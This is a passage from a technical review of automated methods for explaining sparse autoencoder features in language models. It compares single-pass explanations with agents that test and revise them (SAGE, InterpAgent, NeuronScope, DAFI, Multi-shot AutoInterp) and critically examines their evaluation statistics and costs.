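The overall failure rate of 38% comes from only 50 features, so the true rate for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Seven of the failures were output-centric features, which the explainer had little chance of recognising because Delphi never shows it the promoted tokens. Another three explanations were unclear but technically correct. The remaining nine, or 18% of the 50, misdescribed which text activates the feature. That 18% is probably the fairer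 measure of how well a model reads its examples.

### When similar texts fail to activate a feature

Even a correct description of the examples can be a poor guide to the feature, because the examples include only inputs that activate it. Suppose that all of a feature's examples are harmful requests. They would look the same whether the feature was active on all harmful requests or only half of them, so we can't conclude from the examples that it would detect harmful requests reliably.

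Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu studied this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A feature's sensitivity is how often it activates on newly written texts that resemble its examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne use "sensitivity" for explanations that are too broad or too narrow.

For each feature, the team collected 15 examples from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were those that activated the feature most strongly, and the other five came from a sample weighted toward stronger activations. Each example included ten tokens on each side of the active token. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote the new texts, with instructions to keep what the examples had in common and vary only what differed among them.

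They applied this to 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, of which 2,061 were suitable for the test. Most did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne greatly overstate this result when they cite the work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

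To check whether the generated texts were simply bad imitations, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's known examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. The imitations were therefore good by human standards. However, eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite a high interpretability score, and for three of them the generated texts may have failed because no text came before the trigger.

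Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature, such as one for algebra, activates in place of a more general one for mathematics.

These averages probably overstate how sensitive the features are. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 examples or was inactive on more than a tenth of its examples once shortened. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. The second filter is sensible, because a feature that needs a long passage would otherwise be wrongly scored as insensitive. But together, the filters remove rare features and those that depend on distant context, which are likely to be among the hardest to explain. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, filtering by shortened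 examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

Some features had the opposite combination, with high sensitivity and a low interpretability score. Most of these seemed easy to understand when the team looked at them, and the team attributed the low scores to noise in the automatic test. A language model had imitated the examples well enough to activate such a feature, even though its explanation scored badly.

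### Choosing better evidence

The simplest remedy is to show the explainer passages from every level of strength. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 examples, with these median scores:

| Examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

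The gains on fuzzing and detection were small, and the embedding score went down. A wider sample can also make the explanation of an individual feature much worse. One feature was active on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and an explanation based on its strongest examples scored 0.89 on detection. Given a random sample, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.54, little better than guessing. The wider sample helped with "buffer" because the weaker passages had something simple in common with the strong ones, but the food feature's weaker passages mostly obscured the pattern.

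As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five more from each quarter of the feature's activation range. It also tests explanations on near misses, passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. These passages are used only for scoring, so they don't help the explainer write the explanation.

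*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) goes further by changing how explanations are tested, written and revised. The researchers try to prove an explanation wrong using sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found that these sentences are more effective at disproving explanations and expose biases in existing methods. They also replace the single description with a structured one, whose separate components can cover a polysemantic feature's unrelated patterns. They then refine the explanation over several rounds with a tree-based search instead of accepting the first answer. Both the structured format and the tree-based search improved explanation quality.

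Another approach is to train the explainer. *SAEExplainer* uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, with feature activations as the guide. *SAEVerbalizer* explains a feature without example passages. It inserts the feature's direction into a language model whose later layers have been fine-tuned to describe such directions. The trained model can also explain features it has not seen before, including those from separately trained SAEs. Working without examples avoids the bias of the strongest ones, but the method still produces a single, untested explanation.

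Near misses from a text collection have limits too. To find out whether "Hates" matters only in film titles, a researcher would want to test the same words in a book title, or the same title with a different verb, but an ordinary collection may contain neither. A similar passage on which the feature is inactive usually differs from the active ones in several ways, so it can disprove an explanation without showing which part to change. It may not disprove the explanation at all, because a feature with low sensitivity will be inactive on some texts that any sensible description would include. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs new passages that differ in one respect at a time.

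No choice of passages would have been enough to explain the seven output-centric features in the audit, because passages don't show how a feature affects the model's output.

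## How agents test and revise an explanation

An agent can write the passages that a text collection lacks, such as one with "Hates" in a book title, run them through the model, and measure the feature's strength. It then keeps, changes or drops its explanation and writes the next test. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a tool for four kinds of test:

- Positive tests are texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
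- Negative tests are texts that should not. For a feature thought to respond to recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos, to see whether the word "video" was enough.
- Contrastive pairs are two texts that differ only in the element the explanation mentions.
- Break tests are edge cases, written to prove the explanation wrong.

This turned out to be the most useful of the agent's tools.

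Han and colleagues cite an earlier agent, MAIA (2024), that took the same approach to image models. It designed its own experiments, using tools to create test images and collect examples.

### The loop in SAGE

SAGE, the agent that Han and colleagues built, starts with the ten passages on Neuronpedia that activate a feature most strongly, the same evidence that a single pass uses. It proposes four hypotheses instead of writing one answer. Under its instructions, the hypotheses must be claims that a test could disprove, such as "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words", and at least one must describe what will not activate the feature.

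Four roles share the work. An Explainer proposes the hypotheses, a Designer writes a test text for each, an Analyzer examines the activations, and a Reviewer decides what to do next. All four are the same model, GPT-5, with different instructions. After each test, a hypothesis can go four ways:

| Result of the test | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activation, as predicted | Accept | Keep the hypothesis for the final explanation |
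| Little or no activation in repeated tests | Reject | Drop the hypothesis |
| A partial match | Refine | Rewrite the hypothesis and test the new version |
| Activations that contradict the prediction | Refute | Keep the hypothesis for now, and write a different text to find out why it failed |

Despite its name, the "refute" step is a decision to try again. It is useful because a text can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, the trigger word may come too early, or the model may split it into unusual tokens.

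GPT-5 receives the hypothesis, the test text and the measured activation in a prompt and judges, without a formula, whether the activation is strong enough to count. When it writes new tests, it also has the record of all earlier hypotheses, texts and activations.

The loop ends when SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or has run out of turns. The Reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence and can ask for two or three more tests per hypothesis, in at most three rounds of review. Its instructions call for test sentences of three to ten words. Such short sentences make the results easy to read, but they can't reveal a feature that depends on something several sentences earlier. Finally, SAGE combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

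One of its cases is unit 24625 at layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. (The unit belongs to a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input.) Neuronpedia's explanation was that the unit responds to English negative contractions with "n't". If so, it should be active on "won't" and "don't", but when SAGE wrote texts with both, the activation was zero each time. In SAGE's final, much narrower explanation, the unit responds to the "'t" that follows "can" in "can't".

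One contraction that clearly fails to activate the feature is enough to show that the broad explanation is wrong. The narrow explanation needs more support, because every other contraction the agent tries must also fail to activate the feature. SAGE's explanation also includes moderate activations and "occasional spillover", so the feature may respond to more than "can't".

Feature 5125 at layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B is a real example of the "lock" problem. Neuronpedia described it as mentions of multithreading synchronization, which is how programs stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed that the feature responds to locks in Python, C++ and Java code. It also tested "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, and added to the explanation that "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" in ordinary prose have no effect. Neuronpedia's explanation wasn't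 wrong, but it left out this limit.

When SAGE accepts several hypotheses that don't overlap, it reports them all. For one unit in Qwen3-4B, it gave two explanations: the word "amnesty" and a small group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These words look like variations on one spelling pattern, yet the second explanation excludes "hamster" and "Amsterdam". It is unclear whether the unit has two meanings or follows one odd rule that the tests only partly uncovered.

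### SAGE compared with Neuronpedia

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on three models, taking ten random features from each of four layers. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same passages, those that activated each feature most strongly, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of SAGE's testing. In each cell, the first number is Neuronpedia's average and the second is SAGE's.

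| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B, generative | Qwen3-4B, generative | Gemma 2 2B, generative | GPT-OSS-20B, predictive | Qwen3-4B, predictive | Gemma 2 2B, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.22, 0.54 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.62, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.68, 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.57, 0.77 | 0.25, 0.54 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.30, 0.52 | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.36, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.74 |
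| 23 | 0.12, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.68 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.67 |

Generative accuracy, the share of newly written texts that activate the feature, rose in all twelve comparisons, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. The largest gain was at layer 23 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy (the simulation score), the correlation between predicted and real activation strengths on existing text, rose much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71. The median gain was 0.04, and layer 11 of Qwen3-4B showed no gain. Each number is an average over only ten features, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

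SAGE's large gain is in generative accuracy, which measures whether a language model can use the final explanation to write texts that activate the feature. SAGE selects its explanations with a similar test. It repeatedly writes a text from a hypothesis, checks whether the text activates the feature, and keeps the hypotheses that pass. The final score is still legitimate because it uses new texts, and an explanation that lets someone activate a feature at will is useful. But we would expect any method that selects explanations this way to score well, even if its explanations described the rest of the feature's activity no better than before. Predictive accuracy is a more independent check, and SAGE improves it modestly.

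Han and colleagues count a text as a success only if its peak activation exceeds half of the maximum in the ten strongest passages. This threshold favours explanations of a feature's strongest activity, which is rare for most features. It may also explain why about three quarters of the texts fail in the deeper layers of Qwen3-4B, even with SAGE's explanations.

An explanation that is too narrow can easily pass SAGE's main test, a weakness the test shares with generative accuracy. The agent will find the mistake only if one of the other hypotheses is broader, or if it deliberately tests a text just outside the explanation.

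Liu, Li and colleagues, a separate group, got results consistent with this when they retested SAGE on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B. Activation coverage was 84.6%, but boundary rejection was only 72.8%, meaning that more than a quarter of the texts meant to fall just outside SAGE's explanations still activated the feature. Their own agent, DAFI, which also explains a feature's effect on the output, scored above 91% on both measures. But DAFI had an advantage because it uses these two scores to decide what to revise.

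### InterpAgent's ranking

SAGE judges each hypothesis largely by itself. InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe, ranks the hypotheses against each other. For each one, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, and measures the feature on all 24. It then computes seven scores. Four are versions of scores that Paulo and colleagues used: detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding similarity. In the fifth, a language model rates how well the hypothesis fits the strongest examples. The last two compare activation on the two sets of texts, using a significance test and an effect size, Cohen's $d$:

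$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^+ - \bar{a}^-}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{a}^+$ and $\bar{a}^-$ are the average activations on the texts that should and should not activate the feature, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. A value above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. A negative value means the feature activated more strongly on the texts that should not activate it.

The agent ranks all the hypotheses on each score and averages the seven ranks. It then checks where the leading hypothesis is weakest, because that determines how to revise it. For example, a low detection score suggests that the explanation is too broad, so the next version needs an extra condition.

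Averaging ranks is a simple way to combine scores with different units, but it ignores how large the differences are. It also gives extra weight to the gap in activation, because both the significance test and the effect size measure it. More seriously, the fuzzing score, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define it, rewards explanations loose enough to fit almost any token. The agent highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text and counts how often a judge accepts them as the cause, even though most random tokens aren't the cause.

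One feature in their paper shows both what the loop can do and how noisy the ranking is. The single-pass explanation missed that the feature responds to informal French. All four refinements mention it:

| Hypothesis, shortened | Origin | Cohen's $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French in discussions of technology, troubleshooting and online communication | Second refinement | 2.53 | 1.92 |
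| Colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | First refinement | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Informal French in discussions of technology, with pragmatic usage | Fourth refinement | 1.39 | 3.21 |
| Informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting | Third refinement | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting | Single pass | 0.00 | 4.07 |

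The improvement over the single pass looks real. But the first and third refinements have effect sizes of 2.24 and −0.72 even though they are almost the same sentence, so the wording can hardly explain the difference. More likely, the agent happened to write good test texts for the first and poor ones for the third. With 12 texts on each side, a few bad ones are enough to change the ranking.

InterpAgent flags a feature as polysemantic when at least two hypotheses with different meanings have good support and neither beats the other on every score. It flagged one feature for which "coding snippets and equations" competed with terms from medical research. The effect size was 13.07 for the first hypothesis and 0.99 for the second, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. The flag is therefore weak evidence that a feature has two meanings. Two explanations that each capture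 part of a single rule could also trigger it.

### Comparing the wins with chance

To test whether refinement helps, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had InterpAgent rank the single-pass explanation against the refined ones for nearly 2,000 features. A refined explanation ranked first for 64% of features when InterpAgent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently improves on the single pass.

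These percentages sound high because it is natural to compare them with 50%. But each feature had one single-pass explanation and up to four refinements. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, each would come first 20% of the time, and one of the refinements would come first 80% of the time. The detailed results in the paper's appendix make the comparison easy:

| Model and layer | Features | Single pass first | Refinement 1 | Refinement 2 | Refinement 3 | Refinement 4 |
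|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Five equal candidates | | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

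With Claude and Gemini, the single-pass explanation won about as often as chance would predict. Claude's won for 10 of 60 features (16.7%), where chance would give 12. With GPT-4o mini, it won far more often than any individual refinement. The paper suggests that most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds, but the table doesn't support this. Gemini's wins leaned slightly towards the first refinement, Claude's were spread fairly evenly, and GPT-4o mini's first refinement hardly ever won.

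The 80% benchmark is rough because it assumes that the five explanations succeed or fail independently. Many of the refinements are close paraphrases. If their scores always rose and fell together, they would count as a single competitor, and the chance figure would fall to 50%. The results for Claude and Gemini would then be a clear success. But the French example, in which near-identical explanations got very different scores, suggests that the scores don't always move together. The right benchmark is probably between 50% and 80%, and closer to 80% if the tests are noisy. Comparing the single-pass explanation directly with the agent's final one, on the same new texts, would avoid the problem.

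Refinement can still improve an explanation, as it did for the French feature, and there may be many similar cases. But the win rates alone are weak evidence of how common they are.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried their system, InterpAgent, on a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which makes individual neurons much easier to interpret. Earlier researchers had identified by hand four neurons that help the model close quotation marks. InterpAgent's second component, which searches for relevant units, found two of them. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, the search could not detect the other two. The agent then ran its test-and-revise loop on the leading neuron for each of 14 kinds of Python syntax. Its explanations were right for about 75% of the test texts on average, which is well above guessing, although these neurons are much cleaner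 than a typical SAE feature.

### Splitting a unit into separate patterns

SAGE and InterpAgent discover that a unit is polysemantic when several hypotheses survive. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, assume from the start that there may be several patterns. They work on ordinary neurons, where mixed meanings are more common than in SAE features. Their system has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and includes every plausible cue.
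2. Another call splits these explanations into single conditions, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.
3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and the system keeps the most central condition from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these for up to five rounds. In each round it produces eight versions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity on held-out text.

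The system found about five patterns per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and just over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting in step four raised the correlation between predicted and real activity by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the correlation rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The baseline was the same system without step four, so the result shows that rewriting helps, but not whether splitting does.

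NeuronScope splits the explanations rather than the neuron's activity, so the number of patterns depends partly on how the explainer described them. For one neuron in Llama, the baseline explanation was the names of particular American cities, often ones with universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope replaced this with three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two, so these aren't three separate meanings. If the third were right, the neuron would respond to towns in general, and there would be no reason to single out Rolla.

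The paper's worked example, neuron 8893 in the same model, has a different problem. GPT-4o first wrote three explanations, about words such as "calculate", the beginnings of comments in code, and faulty code. NeuronScope split them into 16 conditions and ended with six explanations. None of the six mentions calculation, the whole subject of the first original explanation. One mentions odd or empty double braces. Other examples in the paper show double braces around active tokens, so GPT-4o appears to have mistaken the system's own highlighting for part of the text, an error that remained after five rounds of rewriting.

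An agent that wrote new texts could have caught this with one pair, the same line of code with and without the braces. NeuronScope revises its explanations using scores on existing passages. Those scores show whether one version predicts better than another, but not which part of an explanation is wrong.

### When to stop

More rounds help only up to a point. NeuronScope's scores levelled off after about five rounds. DAFI started an average of 2.9 rounds per feature, and only 8 of 250 features reached its limit of ten. InterpAgent stops early if the same hypothesis stays on top, its average rank is no longer improving much, and new negative texts reveal no more counterexamples.

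Refining an explanation for too long can make it worse. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent reached a correct explanation, kept refining it, and finished with a poorer one. Their long runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and by the end the agent tended to rely on its latest findings and neglect important early ones. Giving it a tool to save observations and recall them before writing the final answer consistently helped. Separately, the agent spent some runs pursuing small gains in its score. DAFI reduces the risk of ending with a poorer explanation by returning the best one from any round.

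### What it costs

Testing takes far more computation than a single pass. The last column below shows each figure multiplied by 131,072, the number of features in one of Gemma Scope's wider SAEs.

| Method | Per feature | For 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, GPT-4o mini | 727 tokens, $0.0002 | $26 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | 16,867 tokens, $0.006 | $800 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $51,000 to $223,000 |
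| DAFI | 758,000 tokens | 99 billion tokens |
| SAGE | 796,000 tokens | 104 billion tokens |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 13.3 million tokens | 1.7 trillion tokens |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the results in the first two rows on the same 26 features, and Liu, Li and colleagues measured those in the last three. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 25 features with instructions to produce the same kinds of explanation as DAFI. Claude Code scored 94.0% on explaining what activates a feature, compared with 91.4% for DAFI, but used more than 17 times as many tokens, including nearly 53 million on one feature.

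InterpAgent is cheap partly because it makes only 13 short calls to a small model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost less than $0.13 per feature even with GPT-5.4. That is probably too low, because the same method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost they measured. If both estimates are off by the same factor, GPT-5.4 would cost about $0.40 per feature, at the bottom of Parkhamchuk and Payne's range.

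Explaining all 30 million features in Gemma Scope with agents would cost between $12 million and $51 million, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It would also take about 24 trillion tokens, at 0.8 million per feature. EleutherAI estimated that a single-pass method could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both less than a cent per feature. Even if model prices fall, agents would still cost many times more than a single pass with the same model.

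DAFI narrows the gap by saving notes on which repairs worked. When Liu, Li and colleagues moved it to a new model and SAE, these notes cut its token use by 14.5% and improved its scores. A trained explainer such as *SAEExplainer* also narrows the gap, because most of the testing happens once, during training, rather than for every feature.

For now, it makes sense to run a single pass on every feature and use agents only for those that matter to a particular investigation or that the single pass failed to explain. Low scores can identify some of those failures, but a wrong explanation can still score well if the test contained no near misses. It is therefore worth testing any feature that researchers rely on, even when its explanation looks good.

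## Features that looked opaque until an agent tested them

In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde tested agents on features that are hard to interpret.

Earlier studies found some features hard to explain, but in most of them a person or a model gave a single explanation without a chance to test it. Maher and colleagues suspect that features may seem uninterpretable partly for this reason.

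Multi-Shot AutoInterp (MSA) uses agents that test and refine their explanations, much as SAGE and InterpAgent do. On SAE features that were difficult to interpret, MSA's explanations gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current automatic methods. The agents also produced insightful explanations of features that had "initially appeared opaque to the authors". One of these features was active on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism.

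The paper's abstract gives these results but few details of the experiment. It doesn't name the model or the SAE, list the agent's tools, or give the number of turns. It also doesn't include the criteria for classifying features as difficult, and the meaning of the 7.7% depends heavily on those criteria.

### What a gain of 7.7% could mean

The figure could be a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. The table shows the result of each reading for three possible starting points, assuming the figure refers to a yes-or-no test on which guessing would score 50%.

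| Accuracy before | After a gain of 7.7 points | Errors removed | After a relative gain of 7.7% | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62.7% | 17% | 59.2% | 9% |
| 65% | 72.7% | 22% | 70.0% | 14% |
| 75% | 82.7% | 31% | 80.8% | 23% |

In every row, more than two thirds of the original errors remain. A typical difficult feature would therefore still be only partly explained.

The average gain of 7.7 points may hide large differences between features. Every feature might have improved slightly, or one in five might have gone from 55% to 93.5% while the rest did not change. The second result would support the paper's claim much better, because a fifth of the difficult features would have turned out to have a clear explanation. There was at least one apparent success, the parallelism feature, but either pattern could include a few of those.

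Selecting difficult features by taking those whose single-pass explanations scored worst can also exaggerate an agent's improvement, because some of those low scores will be bad luck. Suppose features' true scores average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test uses 100 passages. An explanation that scored 55% would then score 58% or 59% on average if it were tested again on new passages. Comparing an agent's score with the original 55% would therefore credit the agent with three or four points of improvement it didn't produce. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the old and new explanations on the same fresh passages.

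An agent also gets several attempts at an explanation, while a single-pass method gets one. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script that tried different strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both Delphi and their full agent. To show that the experiments themselves help, a study would need to give the single-pass method as many attempts as the agent and keep the best one. It is unclear from the abstract whether MSA's baseline got multiple attempts in this way.

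### The parallelism feature

A feature for conceptual parallelism would look opaque in a list of examples because the passages would share no subject and perhaps no distinctive words. One passage might compare how bees and squirrels prepare for winter, and another how two companies responded to a strike. The pattern would be in how one part of each passage relates to another, which is hard to notice when the display highlights individual tokens.

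A wrong explanation would also be easy to believe, because writers often express parallel ideas with repeated words, matching grammar or lists. An explanation could even confuse the concept with its name. For example, a different feature on Neuronpedia, from the older model GPT-2 Small, has two automatic explanations, one about "the concept of 'parallelism'" and the other about the word "parallel".

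The abstract doesn't include the agent's tests, so the invented texts below illustrate how an agent could tell these explanations apart. Each column shows where the feature should be active if it responds to the pattern named at the top.

| Test text | Parallel ideas | Matching grammar | Repeated words | Commas | The word "parallel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees store honey for winter. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn. | active | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
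| Bees store honey for winter. What keeps a squirrel alive in January is the nuts it buried. | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| The kettle boiled slowly. A senator resigned quietly. | inactive | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| She took the clock to a man who said the clock was not worth mending. | inactive | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| The clock, which stopped in March, was, to her surprise, still under warranty. | inactive | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
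| Two streets run parallel to the canal. | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

The second text is the best positive test, since only the first explanation predicts that it will activate the feature. The sentences about the kettle and the senator are a near miss because they match in form but are unrelated. A real test would need many texts of each kind, on different subjects.

An agent could also check where in the text the feature is active. A model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations on a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A feature that detects parallel ideas should therefore be inactive on "Bees store honey for winter", which has no earlier idea to match, and become active only in the sentence about squirrels. If the agent then removes the sentence about bees and runs "Squirrels bury nuts in autumn" alone, the feature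 should be inactive. This is a strong test because the sentence about squirrels stays the same and only its context changes.

The phrase "tokens representing conceptual parallelism" could also describe a simpler feature, one for words that signal a comparison, such as "likewise" and "similarly". An agent could test this with "The office closes at five. Likewise, my uncle plays chess." If the feature is active on "Likewise" here but never on parallel ideas that lack such a word, the simpler description is better.

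Finally, the agent would have to decide before the test whether an ordinary list, such as "apples, pears and plums", counts as conceptual parallelism. If it decides afterwards, it can make the explanation fit either result. Abstract explanations are especially prone to this problem, and a reader may find one illuminating without being able to say what it rules out.

### From one feature to many

Maher and colleagues conclude that features once thought uninterpretable may simply be unsuited to single-shot explanation. They therefore raise their estimate of how many features people could eventually understand, although the abstract doesn't give a number.

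Single-pass methods such as Delphi rely on fixed evidence, but people were never limited to it. Neuronpedia lets visitors test features on their own text, and Bricken's team worked out a puzzling base64 feature without an agent.

That history makes "opaque to the authors" a weak human baseline. It describes a first impression, and we can't tell from the abstract how long the authors looked, whether they tried any test texts, or whether other researchers were also puzzled. An hour of trying test texts might have been enough to explain the parallelism feature. If so, the agent usefully saved them an hour, but it didn't find anything people couldn't have found.

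The next inference, from a good explanation to human understanding, is stronger. If a person can use the agent's explanation to predict how a feature behaves, then people can understand that feature, however hard the explanation was to find. Even if the average score is low, one such case shows that a feature can look opaque and still be understandable.

An agent's explanation of a feature needs evidence that people can use it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, saying that a good explanation is shorter than the observations and lets someone reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't usually help anyone understand it. By this standard, someone who has never seen the feature should be able to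 read the explanation and predict which new passages will activate it. A feeling of insight is not enough. The 7.7% gain doesn't show that people can make these predictions if a language model made them, as is usual in automatic scoring.

It is reasonable to raise the general estimate, as the authors do, but how far depends on what share of features are difficult and what share of those the agents explained well. The abstract gives neither number. If 20% of an SAE's features were difficult and agents explained a fifth of them, the share of features with a good explanation would rise from 80% to 84%. If they explained four fifths, it would rise to 96%.

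Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they conjecture is true. Each opaque feature that turns out to have a usable explanation is a small piece of evidence for this conjecture, though a feature's trigger is only part of an algorithm. Someone could predict perfectly when the parallelism feature is active without knowing how the model detects parallel ideas.

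Maher and colleagues also hope that this approach will help people understand elusive features that matter for safety, or learn "novel, AI-native scientific concepts". The parallelism feature is poor evidence for the second hope. It was apparently hard to recognise, but parallelism is already a familiar concept in the study of rhetoric.

Teaching people a concept they lacked would be a better demonstration. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has worked on something closer to this, teaching superhuman chess concepts to grandmasters, according to the speaker biographies for *From Human Cognition to AI Reasoning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop. In chess, researchers can check whether the students choose better moves afterwards. The equivalent test for a language model's feature would be whether people predict the feature better after learning the concept.

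### Four conditions for a fair comparison

The claim that features look opaque because nobody tests them applies to people as well as models. To check it, a study would have to compare people and models, each with and without the ability to run tests, on the same difficult features. The table shows what the abstract of *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports for each of these four conditions.

| | Examples only | Tools for running tests |
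|---|---|---|
| Person | The authors' first impressions, without a score | Nothing |
| Language model | Current automatic methods | MSA agents |

The 7.7% gain comes from the comparison in the bottom row. That comparison indicates that a model does better with MSA than without it, subject to the doubts about selection and repeated attempts. It can't show whether a person would gain as much from the same tools, or whether the agent is better than a person who has them.

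Suppose people score 55% with examples and 75% with tools, and the agent also scores 75%. Then the features were difficult because nobody had tested them, and an agent is a cheaper way to test them. If people still score 55% with tools while the agent scores 75%, the agent is finding patterns that people miss. MSA's gain over a single pass would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from that gain alone which is true.

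Other studies make some of the missing comparisons, but on different features. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared people with tools, an agent with tools and a model with examples only, but did not include people with examples only. They used 27 features that they had not chosen for difficulty. Paulo and colleagues compared a person with language models, but neither the person nor the models could run tests. Combining the scores from these studies wouldn't work, because a difference between conditions could come from the features or the scoring method.

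A fair test could first give several researchers a fixed time with each feature's examples, and keep the features that none of them could explain well enough to predict activation on new passages. This would define "difficult" by human failure rather than by a language model's low score. Different researchers would then study those features, so that no one had a head start. Half would have only examples and half would have tools. The model would work under the same two conditions, with equal numbers of attempts.

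A separate group of people would then use each explanation to predict the feature's activity on new passages, without knowing who or what had written the explanation. If they could predict accurately using the agent's explanation of a feature that people with tools had failed to explain, the agent would have found something that people had missed but could understand. If a language model could predict accurately using the explanation but the group could not, even after practice, the feature would be a serious candidate for an alien concept.

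## Explaining a feature by its effect on the output

The tests described so far measure how a feature responds to changes in the text. Researchers can also change the feature and read what the model writes. Some features are easier to explain this way, because their examples have nothing visible in common but their effect on the output is obvious.

### Why the inputs can look unrelated

Suppose a feature makes "hair" more likely as the next word. It would be useful after "She tied back her", "This shampoo is for dry" and "At thirty he found his first grey". A person reading these passages sees three topics and three highlighted words, "her", "dry" and "grey". The likely next word connects the passages, but it may not appear in the text, because writers don't always choose the most likely word.

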